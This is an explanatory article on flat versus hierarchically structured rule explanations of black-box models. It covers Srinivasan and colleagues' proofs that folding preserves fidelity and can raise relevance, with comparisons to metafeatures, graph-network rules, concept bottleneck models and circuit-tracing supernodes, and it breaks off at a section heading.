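# Structured and flat explanations: when hierarchical rules make a model's decision easier to audit

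## What are flat and structured explanations?

One way to explain why a machine-learning model assigned a case to a class is to give an if-then rule that reaches the same conclusion from the case's properties. A flat explanation lists all the properties in a single line. A structured explanation groups them into a few intermediate concepts, defines each concept separately, and draws the conclusion from the concepts, much as lawyers define "the Premises" once in a lease and then use the term throughout. The two explanations can be logically equivalent.

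Since the 1980s, researchers in inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples, have written programs that invent such concepts. *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (Srinivasan, Vig and Bain, 2018) applied the idea to explanations of a neural network's predictions and compared the flat and structured forms of the same explanation.

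### A readable stand-in for an opaque model

A deep neural network computes its answer through layers of weighted sums, and people can't read the reasons for that answer from the weights. One response is to keep the network for prediction and build a second, readable model, usually called a surrogate, for explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues point to a precedent from the 1980s, when programs constructed symbolic rules for tasks that people performed without explicit rules.

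A surrogate can cover the whole model. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for running logical queries on explanations, fits a small decision tree to the labels a trained network gives the data, instead of the true labels. The tree therefore describes the network, including its mistakes. Srinivasan and colleagues see a trade-off: a symbolic model that reproduces a network exactly may be no easier to follow than the network, while one that only approximates it may disagree with it too often because the available vocabulary is too poor.

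Local explanations avoid the trade-off because they have to match the model only on one case and its neighbourhood, the cases much like it. LIME, published by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, produces such explanations on request, one prediction at a time. Each explanation may not hold for cases outside that neighbourhood. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) adds that local surrogates take more computation and are sensitive to the settings used to build them, whereas global surrogates are efficient but handle complicated local behaviour poorly.

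Rules can explain a single prediction or a whole model. Anchors explains a single prediction with a set of conditions under which the model gives the same output with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a tolerance. It is still a common baseline, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). The method in *CFIRE* (2025) combines local explanations into a rule set for the whole model, in which each rule has its own conditions. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) treats a rule set as a hybrid, in which the whole set is a global model and the one rule that fires for a particular case is a local explanation.

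Whether local or global, the rule explains the model rather than the world. For example, the journal version of the 2018 paper (Srinivasan, Vig and Bain, 2019) reports results on a noisy data set of possible carcinogens. The network classified about 68% of the compounds correctly, yet the rules matched its predictions on about 99% of neighbouring cases (the neighbourhoods were small, three compounds on average). A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction is what an auditor needs, as long as nobody mistakes it for an explanation of why the compound causes cancer.

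### The eastbound train

The standard toy problem in this field is a set of drawings of goods trains, which Ryszard Michalski devised in the early 1980s. Some trains travel east and some west, and the task is to find a rule that separates them by the properties of their cars and loads. Suppose a model classes a train as eastbound, and the explanation consists of four facts: the train has a short car, a closed car, a three-wheeled car and a car with a triangular load.

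Each of these facts is a feature, a yes-or-no property of a case that a model or a rule can use. In the notation of logic programming, with the arrow read as "if" and the commas as "and", the flat explanation is

```
eastbound(x) ← short_car(x), closed_car(x),
               three_wheeled_car(x), triangular_load(x)
```

where x stands for any train. The structured explanation groups the conditions in pairs:

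```
eastbound(x) ← A(x), B(x)
A(x) ← short_car(x), closed_car(x)
B(x) ← three_wheeled_car(x), triangular_load(x)
```

A and B are intermediate concepts, also called invented features or invented predicates. A person or program created each one by combining two features and giving the pair a symbol. Neither appears in the original descriptions of the trains.

Folding turns a flat explanation into a structured one by replacing a group of conditions with a concept that stands for them. Unfolding reverses this by replacing each concept with its definition. For example, replacing A in "eastbound if A and B" with its definition gives "eastbound if short car, closed car and B". Replacing B in the same way restores the flat rule with its four original conditions.

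The flat rule doesn't determine how its conditions should be grouped. Four conditions can be split into two groups in seven ways, and all seven unfold to the same flat rule. Pairing the short car with the triangular load and the closed car with the three wheels would be equally correct, though probably odder to read. Concepts can also nest, with one defined partly in terms of another.

Under Srinivasan and colleagues' fairly strict definition of a structured explanation, the main rule may contain only invented concepts, so any condition left over from the grouping becomes its own one-feature concept. Each concept must have exactly one definition. At least one concept must combine two or more original features, since otherwise the structure would only rename each feature.

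### Explaining a deep relational machine

Srinivasan and colleagues set out to explain a deep relational machine, a type of neural network that Huma Lodhi proposed in 2013. It has several hidden layers, and its inputs are logical features instead of raw measurements. In chemistry, for example, one input might be 1 if the molecule contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring and 0 otherwise, with the rings defined by existing chemical knowledge. The network is as opaque as any other, but a chemist can look up what each input means, so a rule written in terms of those inputs is readable in a way that a rule about single pixels would not be.

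The experiments covered seven biochemical problems, including predicting mutagens and carcinogens and comparing Alzheimer's drugs. A program drew the features at random from a constrained logical language, and the resulting networks had between about 200 and 7,100 inputs, depending on the problem.

To explain one prediction, the method first finds the case's active features, which are the features that are true of it. It then collects the case's neighbourhood, the training cases that differ from it in at most five features, or ten in a second setting. The network classifies these neighbours too. The method then searches combinations of active features for the one that, read as a rule, agrees best with the network across the neighbourhood. That combination is the flat explanation. After finding it, the method looks for a way to split its conditions into two groups, each with its own concept.

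One compound in the carcinogen data shows how much a flat explanation leaves out. The network had 2,196 input features, 397 of them active for this compound. The flat explanation used five and agreed with the network on every neighbouring case. The method derived three different structured explanations from the same five conditions, and these did too.

### Grouping is one step, naming another

All three structured versions of that example label their concepts F₁,₁ and F₁,₂. In one version F₁,₁ stands for a combination of genetic test results, in another for a different combination, and in the third for both together. The labels don't describe the concepts, so a reader has to check the definition of F₁,₁ in each version.

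Invented concepts normally lack meaningful names. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a textbook example. A program learning "grandparent" from facts about mothers and fathers may invent a relation called `inv`, which has two alternative definitions, one for mothers and one for fathers. `inv` is easy to recognise as "parent". (Its two definitions would put it outside the 2018 notion of a structured explanation.) Few invented concepts outside textbooks are so easy to recognise, and naming them by hand takes a subject expert, which Gentili and colleagues consider usually unfeasible. They describe naming as even more neglected than invention.

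Gentili and colleagues tested language models' ability to supply names on some hand-crafted rules and found it promising, but this is modest evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues more generally that language models are exceptionally good at proposing names and definitions, but that a proposed concept must still be validated by prediction and experiment. *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues, 2022) describes neural networks in which every node has a logical definition composed from those of the nodes before it, but someone must still put the result into words.

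A name can also be wrong. The concept A above holds when a train has a short car and a closed car, which need not be the same car, so "short closed car" would be the wrong name for it. A train with a short open car and a long closed one satisfies A but has no short closed car. Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two trains that each have a short car and a closed car, but only one has a car that is both. The two conditions are easy to confuse. When the 2018 paper introduces the trains, it rewrites a rule about one short closed car as two separate features, "has a short car" and "has a closed car", as if the rules were equivalent, although the rewritten one covers more trains.

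In the journal version, Srinivasan and colleagues define a feature for a single car that is both short and closed. Their example supposes that such cars are known to be especially important, so they add the definition to the background knowledge to let the new feature outrank the two existing ones. Grouping those two features would not have produced it, because folding only abbreviates conditions already in the rule. Folding cannot add the requirement that the same car be both short and closed, though a careless name may lead readers to think it has.

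### What an auditor does with an explanation

An audit here means a person's check of whether a model's decision rests on acceptable grounds and, if not, where it goes wrong. This involves several kinds of work. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite 2016 experiments in which Piltaver and others timed people on "classify", "explain", "validate" and "discover" tasks with decision trees, and measured how the times changed with the structure of the tree.

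Classifying means applying the rule to another case to predict the model's output. Fürnkranz and colleagues use this task to define comprehensibility. They consider one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. To apply the train rule, the auditor has to look for four features. To apply the structured version, the auditor has to look for the same four and then assemble them.

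To check an explanation, a reader starts with the case it explains and asks whether this train really has a closed car, and whether a closed car is a sensible reason for calling it eastbound. The second question requires knowledge of the subject that cannot be found in the rule itself.

An auditor may also ask what would have changed the outcome. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) presents a rule-based surrogate that can be queried in several ways, and treats this question as a separate kind of request. The program returns the rule that covers the case when asked why the model predicted this class. It also returns a neighbouring rule with a different conclusion when asked which other class the case comes closest to. A single rule is a weaker guide to what would have changed the outcome. If the closed car were open, and the train had no other closed car, the eastbound rule would no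 longer apply, but the auditor could only find out whether the network's prediction would change by running it on the altered train.

Finding a fault is the hardest of these tasks. Suppose the shape of the load has nothing to do with a train's direction, and the network has learned a coincidence in the training data. The flat rule lists the load condition alongside the other three, while the structured rule puts it in the definition of B, with the three-wheeled car, so the auditor has to read that definition to find it. But an auditor who already has reason to distrust everything about wheels and loads can set B aside as a unit and examine only A.

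Srinivasan and colleagues did not test any of this on people. They note that building an expert's preferences into the explanations does not guarantee that the expert will understand them, and they leave that question to later experiments. They support structure with two formal claims. The first is that grouping preserves fidelity, the share of cases in the neighbourhood on which the explanation and the model agree. The second is that grouping can raise relevance, a measure that extends an expert's ranking of how much each term matters to the problem to the whole explanation.

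## Why does grouping leave fidelity unchanged, and when does it not?

Folding only abbreviates a rule, so the rule's answers and fidelity stay the same whichever conditions are grouped together. Other methods also called grouping build new inputs first, then fit a rule or a model to them. The fitted rule or model computes something different, so its fidelity can rise or fall.

### Neighbourhood and fidelity

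A case's neighbourhood contains the training cases whose feature lists differ from its own in at most five places, or ten in the wider setting. Srinivasan and colleagues count the differences because straight-line distance is unreliable for lists this long. In the carcinogen example, which has 2,196 features, a neighbour in the narrower setting matches the original compound on at least 2,191 of them.

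Srinivasan, Vig and Bain explain in the journal version that taking neighbours only from the training data ties every explanation to cases the network was trained on. They consider this important in biological applications.

Let E⁺ be the neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the original case, and E⁻ the neighbours that it puts in another class. The true classes play no part. A rule agrees with the network on a member of E⁺ if the rule applies to it, and on a member of E⁻ if the rule does not apply. Fidelity is the share of agreements:

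```
            agreements in E⁺ + agreements in E⁻
fidelity =  -----------------------------------
                     |E⁺| + |E⁻|
```

Suppose the eastbound train has 20 neighbours, and the network classes 12 as eastbound and 8 as westbound. The flat four-condition rule covers 11 of the 12 and excludes 7 of the 8, so its fidelity is (11 + 7)/20, or 0.9. Suppose also that the train it misses has no three-wheeled car. The train it wrongly covers meets all four conditions, but the network classes it as westbound.

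The structured rule makes the same two errors on these trains, so its fidelity is still 18/20. The missed train has no three-wheeled car, so concept B is false and the rule still does not apply. The wrongly covered train satisfies both A and B, so the rule still applies. The results for the other 18 trains do not change.

Some errors are unavoidable for any rule of this kind, grouped or not. The method builds a rule only from features of the original case, so the rule can exclude a neighbour only by using one of those features that the neighbour lacks. In the smaller setting there are at most five such features. If a neighbour has every feature of the original case and one more, no such rule can exclude it, and fidelity cannot reach 1 if the network puts that neighbour in another class.

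A problem also arises when the network puts all the neighbours in the same class as the original case. Any single feature they share then gives a rule with perfect fidelity, whether or not that feature contributed to the prediction.

### Why folding changes nothing

The proof uses the minimal model, a standard idea from logic programming. Rules and known facts together form a program, and its minimal model contains only the facts that follow from it. One computes it by starting from the known facts, adding the conclusions of every rule whose conditions hold, and repeating until nothing new appears. Any statement outside this set counts as false. A rule covers a train exactly when the minimal model contains the statement that the train is eastbound.

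According to a known result that Srinivasan and colleagues take over, folding leaves the minimal model unchanged if four conditions hold:

- The conditions that the concept replaces must match its definition exactly, apart from the names of the variables.
- A variable that the definition keeps to itself must not occur elsewhere in the rule. Take the rule "eastbound if the train has a car y, y is short and y is closed". If "has a short car" replaces the first two conditions, the remaining condition, "y is closed", no longer has any link to the train. A closed car on some other train would satisfy it.
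- Separate variables in the definition must stand for separate variables in the rule. Otherwise a concept that allows two cars, one short and one closed, could replace a condition about one car that is both.
- The concept must have only one definition. If A also held for every train with a long car, "eastbound if A and B" would cover trains that the flat rule excludes.

The structured explanations in the 2018 paper meet these conditions automatically. Each concept groups whole features, and a feature such as `short_car(x)` takes only the train x as its argument. The car appears only inside the feature's definition, so folding never separates a condition from the car it describes. The method also gives each concept a new symbol and a single definition.

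The rest of the proof, Remark 27 in the 2018 paper, takes two steps. Start with the background knowledge K and the flat rule, and add the definitions D of the invented concepts. The minimal model grows, because it now records which trains satisfy A and which satisfy B. It gains no new statements about which trains are eastbound, since the flat rule does not mention A or B. Then replace the flat rule with the folded one. By the known result, this leaves the minimal model as it was. In symbols, with MM for the minimal model and S for any finite set of statements that assign a case to a class:

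```
S ∩ MM(K ∪ {flat rule}) = S ∩ MM(K ∪ {flat rule} ∪ D)
                        = S ∩ MM(K ∪ {folded rule} ∪ D)
```

The agreements in E⁺ are the cases whose class statement is in the minimal model, and the agreements in E⁻ are those whose class statement is not. Folding changes neither set, so the two rules have the same fidelity and make the same mistakes.

This argument holds for any finite set of cases S, near the original or far from it, so the two rules also have the same accuracy against the true classes. It does not depend on the network either, because it uses only the labels the network gives to the neighbours. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain point out that their method applies to any opaque model that takes relational features as inputs.

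Mathematically, this is a small result, similar to the fact that (a × b) × (c × d) equals a × b × c × d. It is useful because searching for an explanation then takes much less computation.

### The flat rule first, the grouping afterwards

The carcinogen compound has 397 active features. Any subset of them could be the body of a flat rule, which gives about 10¹¹⁹ candidates. If the method also had to score every grouping of every subset, there would be many more, since a rule with ten conditions can be split into two groups in 511 ways.

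Grouping cannot change fidelity, so Srinivasan and colleagues compute fidelity only for flat rules. Their program runs a beam search over the subsets and keeps the five best rules it finds, which may not include the best rule overall. It looks for a grouping only after this search.

The method ranks explanations by fidelity first and uses the expert's relevance ranking only to break ties. Several flat rules may tie for the highest fidelity, and the method has to keep all of them because one may group better than another.

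Srinivasan and colleagues considered other ways to combine the two criteria. A full Bayesian score would need a numerical prior probability for each explanation, and they see no obvious way to supply one. The usual choice, a prior that shrinks with the length of the rule, is mathematically convenient but may not reflect what an expert finds relevant. One explanation could instead be preferred to another only if it is at least as good on both criteria, but this leaves many pairs unranked. They also show some statistical support for putting fidelity first. If two rules cover the same proportion of all possible cases, and one gets at least as many neighbours right in both E⁺ and E⁻, that rule also makes the network's labels at least as probable.

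Under the dictionary ordering, a rule that mixes unrelated features beats a coherent one if it agrees with the model on a single extra neighbour, even if an expert would much prefer the coherent one. In a neighbourhood of 20 cases, that is a fidelity difference of 0.05. Grouping can improve the presentation of the winning rule, but it doesn't affect which flat rule wins.

### Fidelity on the seven chemistry problems

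In 2018, Srinivasan and colleagues measured the fidelity of their rules by ten-fold cross-validation. They trained the network on nine tenths of the compounds, explained its predictions for the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth. The averages for the two neighbourhood settings follow, with the numbers of neighbours and conditions rounded up.

| Problem | Neighbours (5 / 10 places) | Fidelity (5 / 10 places) | Conditions in the rule (5 / 10 places) |
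|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagens | 5 / 20 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 1 / 2 |
| Carcinogens | 3 / 27 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 1 / 3 |
| DssTox (toxicity) | 19 / 83 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 3 / 4 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: Amine | 9 / 23 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 2 / 2 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: Choline | 14 / 53 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 2 / 3 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: Scop | 8 / 26 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 2 / 2 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: Toxic | 12 / 42 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 2 / 3 |

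Fidelity ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 in the smaller neighbourhoods. In the larger ones, it fell on all seven problems, to between 0.83 and 0.97. It fell most for the carcinogens, whose neighbourhoods also grew by the largest factor, from about three compounds to about 27. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that a small neighbourhood puts few constraints on a rule, so a short rule can match it well.

The highest fidelity figures were thus the easiest to achieve. For the carcinogens, a typical rule in the small setting had one condition and needed to match three compounds. Fidelity was lower for DssTox, but its rules had to match 19 compounds in the small setting and 83 in the large one, and fidelity fell by only 0.02 between the two.

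The search also chose each rule for its agreement with the same neighbours that Srinivasan and colleagues then used to score it. The figures therefore show how closely a short rule can fit the network's labels on known compounds, but are weaker evidence of how well the rule would predict the network's answer for a new compound nearby.

All these scores are for flat rules. The proof shows that the structured versions have the same scores, so the experiment doesn't need to test whether grouping preserves fidelity, and it doesn't. The table does show that the rules often had few conditions to group. A rule with one condition has no structured form. The method cannot structure a rule with two conditions either, because splitting them into two groups would only give each condition a new name.

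### What agreement on outputs leaves open

Fidelity is not evidence that the network itself works in two stages, first detecting A and B and then combining them, though a structured explanation may suggest this. The carcinogen rule's five conditions can be split into two groups in 15 ways, and all 15 versions have perfect fidelity because they give the same answers. The score therefore can't show which version's concepts, if any, the network computes.

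The flat rule has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Neighbours share nearly all their features, so a feature the network ignores can stand in for one it uses if the two occur together in these few cases.

Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that causality plays no explicit role in their explanations, although people normally expect it in a good explanation. They suggest that an expert's ranking may help indirectly, since features that cause nothing should rank low. For a causal explanation, the program would also have to query the network about altered cases and get accurate predictions. They did not know how well a deep relational machine would do on inputs very different from its training data.

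One way to close the gap is to build a network whose inner nodes have known definitions, so that the intermediate concepts are part of the computation. Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues did this with networks of composed features, and on synthetic data they could identify the appropriate explanations from the structure. But they also use these networks as "explanation machines" for other black-box models, and there the gap returns. The concepts are part of the explaining network, and the black-box model may compute the same answers differently.

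### Merging features before fitting the rules

The invariance proof starts from a finished flat rule, so it does not cover the method in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021), which groups the features before any rule exists.

Some models use thousands of sparse features, such as a model that predicts a person's gender from the Facebook pages they have liked. One study's Facebook data covered 6,733 people and 5,357 pages, and more than 98% of the entries were zero. So a rule about one page applies to hardly anyone, and a rule set that imitates the whole model may need hundreds or thousands of rules.

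Their remedy is to merge related features into "metafeatures". Experts can do this by hand, for instance by putting all the pages about machine learning into one category. A program can also do it by factorising the data. If X is the table of people and pages, the program looks for two smaller tables L and R whose product is close to X:

```
X  ≈  L × R
(people × pages)   (people × metafeatures)   (metafeatures × pages)
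```

Ramon and colleagues then assign each page to the metafeature with the largest entry in that page's column of R. A person's value for a metafeature is the share of their likes that fall into that group. Finally, they fit a small decision tree to the original model's predictions, using the metafeatures as inputs. The tree can be at most five splits deep, which limits it to 32 rules.

A concept in a folded rule means "all of these", whereas a condition on a metafeature is closer to "enough of these, no matter which", so it isn't shorthand for a few conditions on pages. Suppose a group contains 40 pages and a simplified rule requires at least three likes among them. Written in terms of pages, that one condition becomes 9,880 alternatives, one for each set of three pages.

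Merging pages into metafeatures can lower fidelity. Two people who like different pages in the same group may have identical metafeatures, but the original model still uses the pages and may classify them differently. When it does, no rule written in metafeatures can match the model on both people. Merging can also raise fidelity, because a broad condition covers many more people, so 32 rules can account for more of the model's decisions.

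Ramon and colleagues compared rules built from metafeatures with rules built from the original features on nine data sets, each with between 1,682 and 190,991 features. Overall, the rules with metafeatures imitated the models better. The study measured fidelity as agreement with the model across held-out cases, not in the neighbourhood of a single case. The researchers tuned the number of metafeatures, from 10 to 1,000, for fidelity on separate validation data, while rules built from the original features have no such setting.

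The result supports merging when the data are sparse and the rule set has to stay small. It provides little evidence about how understandable the rules are, because Ramon and colleagues assumed that the metafeatures were meaningful and ran no tests with people.

### Rules for a graph network

A newer example comes from networks that classify the nodes of a graph. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) reports results on Cora, a set of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. The data record which of 1,433 words each paper contains. The model assigns each paper to one of seven topics using a weighted sum of the words in that paper and in papers up to two citation links away.

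The method first finds a sufficient set of words for each prediction. It starts with every word that could affect the paper's score and tries to remove them one by one. It removes a word if the predicted topic would still hold under the worst combination of removed words being present or absent, and keeps it otherwise. No remaining word can be removed without losing the guarantee that the prediction holds. On Cora, the resulting sets had a median of 32 entries, though one had 2,426.

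These sets are too specific to combine directly, because each entry names a word in a particular paper. Cavalcante and Rocha therefore merge the entries into broader conditions of the form "this word appears in the explanation through some paper two links away". They train a decision tree to reproduce the model's predictions from these conditions, then read the rules off its branches.

On Cora, 77 rules agreed with the model on 90.7% of test papers. The rival method LogicXGNN, with the same limit on tree depth, needed 318 rules and reached 78.6%. On Citeseer, another citation network, 72 rules reached 83.5%, while LogicXGNN reached 76.6% with 445. Both methods reached 100% on a small synthetic graph, where LogicXGNN needed four rules and the other method needed six.

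The experiment compares two methods that both construct their own conditions. LogicXGNN builds its conditions from the shape of a node's surroundings and the model's internal representation of the node. Neither method uses a flat rule in the original terms, so the result doesn't show that structured explanations are better than flat ones.

A more serious problem with the 90.7% is that the new conditions depend on the answer the rules are supposed to reproduce. The removal procedure always discards a word that does not favour the predicted topic over at least one rival, so the surviving words contain information about which topic the model chose. To apply one of the rules to a new paper, a person would first have to run the model and compute the explanation for its prediction. This is acceptable for summarising the model's behaviour, but the figure probably overstates how well someone could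 predict the model from a paper's words alone.

Merging the conditions also removes the guarantee of sufficiency. Each original set of words is provably sufficient for one prediction, but the merged conditions no longer show which neighbouring paper supplied a word or how strongly that paper counts. Cavalcante and Rocha state that their global rules lack this guarantee and rely on measured fidelity instead.

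### Models that predict through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models build the grouping into the model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named them in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the model estimates named concepts from the input, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs, and a second part predicts the outcome, such as the severity of arthritis, from those estimates alone. The intermediate concepts are therefore a real stage of the computation, which a folded rule could not guarantee.

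It is less certain that the concepts mean what their names suggest. The first part usually passes on a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Estimates of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "bone spurs present", but the model can learn in training to use the difference to carry other information that helps predict the outcome. This is called leakage. Someone who reads only the names will think the prediction rests entirely on bone spurs, when part of it rests on unnamed information.

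Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). In one of their examples, the only concepts were whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. Those two facts barely help determine whether any other digit is odd or even, yet a model given only the estimated concept values did clearly better than chance.

Leakage also interferes with a main attraction of these models, which is that an expert can correct a concept and see the prediction change. If an expert replaces 0.91 with 1, the correction also removes the hidden information, so the prediction may get worse even though the concept is now right. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of leakage, one for the extra information a concept carries about the outcome and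 one for the extra information it carries about other concepts. Both strongly predicted how models behaved when someone corrected their concepts.

Passing on only yes or no limits the information the channel can carry, which usually lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. A folded rule has no such channel. Its concepts are exact combinations of yes-or-no features, and anyone can check them against their definitions.

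### Supernodes in language models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic group features found inside a language model. They first train a more readable substitute for part of the model. The substitute represents the computation with many features, few of which are active at once. For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes include the active features and whose links show how strongly one feature contributes to another.

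Such a graph can be too large to read even after the researchers remove the weak links. They label each feature based on the texts that activate it and group features with related meanings and similar roles into a "supernode". In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trace how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One supernode contains features related to Texas, and others contain features that promote naming a capital or saying "Austin".

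Matching outputs would be poor evidence for such a graph, because the researchers add correction terms for each prompt that make the substitute model reproduce the original model's output exactly. Without these corrections, the largest substitute model in *Circuit Tracing* matched the original model's next word or word fragment on about half of a varied set of prompts.

Intervening in the original model is the more informative check. If the Texas group is labeled correctly, suppressing it should weaken "Austin", and replacing it with features for another state should change the answer to that state's capital. When the researchers substituted features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The 2018 fidelity score cannot provide this kind of evidence about the model's inner workings. In May 2025, Anthropic supported the release of circuit-tracer, an open-source library that lets other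 researchers build such graphs for openly available models and repeat this kind of test.

A successful intervention is evidence for the group as a whole, but it doesn't show that every feature belongs in the group or that the label describes what the group does on other prompts. People choose the groups by judgement. The researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

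## How can grouping raise relevance, and what does the measure capture?

A flat rule that mixes important and unimportant terms gets a single relevance score. A structured version gets a separate score for each concept, and it needs only one good concept to rank above the flat rule. Grouping can therefore raise relevance without changing the rule's answers. Relying on one good concept is also the measure's main weakness, because the remaining concepts can be as mixed as the flat rule was.

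### A complaint about mixed rules

The idea of ranking terms comes from earlier work on programs that learn logical rules. Srinivasan, King and Bain (2003) found in *An Empirical Study of the Use of Relevance Information* that such programs could make good use of an expert's ranking of the available terms by relevance to the task.

In the 2018 paper, Srinivasan and colleagues quote the expert, Ross King, who gives two reasons for finding a rule more probable: its terms are more relevant, and they belong together. He complains that hypotheses often "seem to mix apples and oranges together", which makes little sense to him. He adds that a program may mix terms to express something that the available terms can't easily express.

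King also supplied the rankings for the seven chemistry problems. Each type of term has a numbered label, and a higher number means greater relevance. For the carcinogens, atoms and bonds have label 1, functional groups and rings label 2, carcinogenic alerts label 3, and genetic test outcomes label 4. The mutagens have five labels and the four Alzheimer's problems have two. DssTox has only one, because all its ranked terms describe atoms and bonds.

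These numbers only give an order. The step from 1 to 2 may be much larger or smaller than the step from 3 to 4, so averaging the labels in a rule would be meaningless. Srinivasan and colleagues use the lowest and highest labels instead.

### From labels to intervals

The relevance of a feature is the interval from the lowest to the highest label among the terms in its definition. In the train example, the terms "short" and "closed" have label 2, and the terms for wheels and loads have label 1. "Has a short car" therefore has the interval [2,2], and "has a three-wheeled car" has [1,1]. A feature requiring a short car with a triangular load would have [1,2].

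The relevance of a flat rule is a single interval that runs from the lowest label in any of its features to the highest. A structured rule has one interval for each concept in its main line, which the method computes from all the features in that concept's definition. Its relevance is the set of these intervals:

```
relevance(flat rule)       = { [lowest label, highest label] }
relevance(structured rule) = { interval of A, interval of B, ... }
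```

One interval ranks at least as high as another if both its ends do:

```
[a, b] ≤ [c, d]   if   a ≤ c  and  b ≤ d
```

This leaves some pairs unranked. With four labels, for example, [2,3] has a better lower end than [1,4] but a worse upper end.

Definition 31 in the 2018 paper extends the comparison to sets of intervals. A set S′ ranks at least as high as a set S if, for every interval in S, some interval in S′ ranks at least as high. The same interval in S′ may do this for several intervals in S. Two sets tie if each ranks at least as high as the other.

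The journal version splits this definition into two without changing its meaning. Srinivasan and colleagues also note there that different sets can tie. For example, {[2,5], [3,6]} ties with {[3,6]}, because [3,6] ranks above [2,5]. Adding a worse concept to a rule therefore does not lower the rule's rank.

### The seven groupings of the train rule

The flat train rule contains labels 1 and 2, so its relevance is {[1,2]}. The clean grouping from the first section puts the short car with the closed car in A, and the three wheels with the triangular load in B, so its relevance is {[2,2], [1,1]}. The interval [2,2] ranks above [1,2], so the clean grouping ranks at least as high as the flat rule. The flat rule has no interval that matches [2,2], so the clean grouping ranks strictly higher.

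The bad grouping in the 2018 paper pairs the closed car with the three wheels, and the short car with the triangular load. Both concepts then have the interval [1,2], and the rule's relevance is {[1,2]}, the same as the flat rule's.

Srinivasan and colleagues compare only these two groupings, but their definitions also give a score for the other five ways to split the four conditions in two:

| One concept | Other concept | Relevance | Compared with the flat rule |
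|---|---|---|---|
| short, closed | wheels, load | {[2,2], [1,1]} | higher |
| short | closed, wheels, load | {[2,2], [1,2]} | higher |
| closed | short, wheels, load | {[2,2], [1,2]} | higher |
| short, wheels | closed, load | {[1,2]} | tie |
| short, load | closed, wheels | {[1,2]} | tie |
| wheels | short, closed, load | {[1,1], [1,2]} | tie |
| load | short, closed, wheels | {[1,1], [1,2]} | tie |

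The three groupings that rank above the flat rule tie with each other, although only one separates the two kinds of term.

### Why grouping never lowers relevance

Remark 36 ("Structuring can increase relevance") in the 2018 paper proves that a structured rule always ranks at least as high as the flat rule it came from.

To prove this, suppose the flat rule has the interval [l, h]. Some feature in the rule contains the highest label, h, and some concept must include that feature, since the concepts together cover all the conditions. The highest label in that concept is also h, because no feature in the rule has a higher label. Its lowest label is at least l, because the concept uses only features from the flat rule. Its interval therefore matches or beats [l, h], which completes the proof because the flat rule has no other interval.

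The train example in the journal version contains a mistaken claim that the bad grouping does not rank at least as high as the flat rule. Both have the relevance {[1,2]}, and the proof shows that the grouping must rank at least as high. The example still shows that grouping doesn't always increase relevance.

Grouping can raise relevance only if some concept's lowest label is above the rule's lowest label, because a concept's highest label can't exceed the rule's highest. The rule must therefore have at least one feature that never takes the lowest label. It also needs at least three conditions, since splitting two conditions would only rename them.

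Srinivasan and colleagues' procedure for finding groupings is slightly stricter. It accepts a grouping only if the improved concept also reaches the highest label in the rule. Suppose a rule has three features with the intervals [1,3], [2,2] and [1,1]. Separating the middle feature gives {[2,2], [1,3]}, which ranks above the flat rule's {[1,3]}. The procedure rejects this grouping and returns the flat rule because the improved concept stops at label 2.

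The result also depends on leaving some terms out of the ranking. Every train feature contains the term "has a car", which links the train to the car, and the 2018 paper gives this term no label. If it had label 1, every feature's interval would start at 1, and no grouping of the train rule could raise its relevance.

### One good concept is enough

Of the three higher-ranked groupings, the lopsided ones are hard to defend. One puts the short car on its own and leaves the closed car, the three wheels and the triangular load together. A reader who objected to the flat rule because it mixed different kinds of properties would find three of the four still mixed.

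It still ties with the clean grouping, because [2,2] ranks above everything in either set. Srinivasan and colleagues explain the benefit of grouping differently, writing that in a good structuring each interval is narrower than the flat rule's and therefore ranks higher. But the ordering isn't based on width. The interval [1,1] is narrower than [1,2] but ranks below it.

Reversing the matching, so that every concept in the structured rule has to match or beat the flat rule's interval, would stop a single good concept from being enough, but it would also rank the clean grouping below the flat rule. The clean grouping's concept B has the interval [1,1], which falls short of the flat rule's [1,2] at the upper end. The lopsided grouping would tie with the flat rule, since its mixed concept has exactly the interval [1,2].

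Requiring both kinds of matching is even worse, because the lopsided grouping then ranks strictly above the flat rule, while the clean grouping and the flat rule become incomparable. The mixed concept does well because it contains the closed car, which raises its upper end to 2. B contains only low-ranked terms, and adding an unrelated high-ranked term would improve its score under the reversed matching.

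Counting the conditions that share a concept with terms of a different label would match King's complaint more closely. The count is zero for the clean grouping, three for the lopsided one, and four for both the bad grouping and the flat rule. The count would need a further criterion to reward grouping, since a rule with every condition in a separate concept would also score zero.

### The gain comes from splitting

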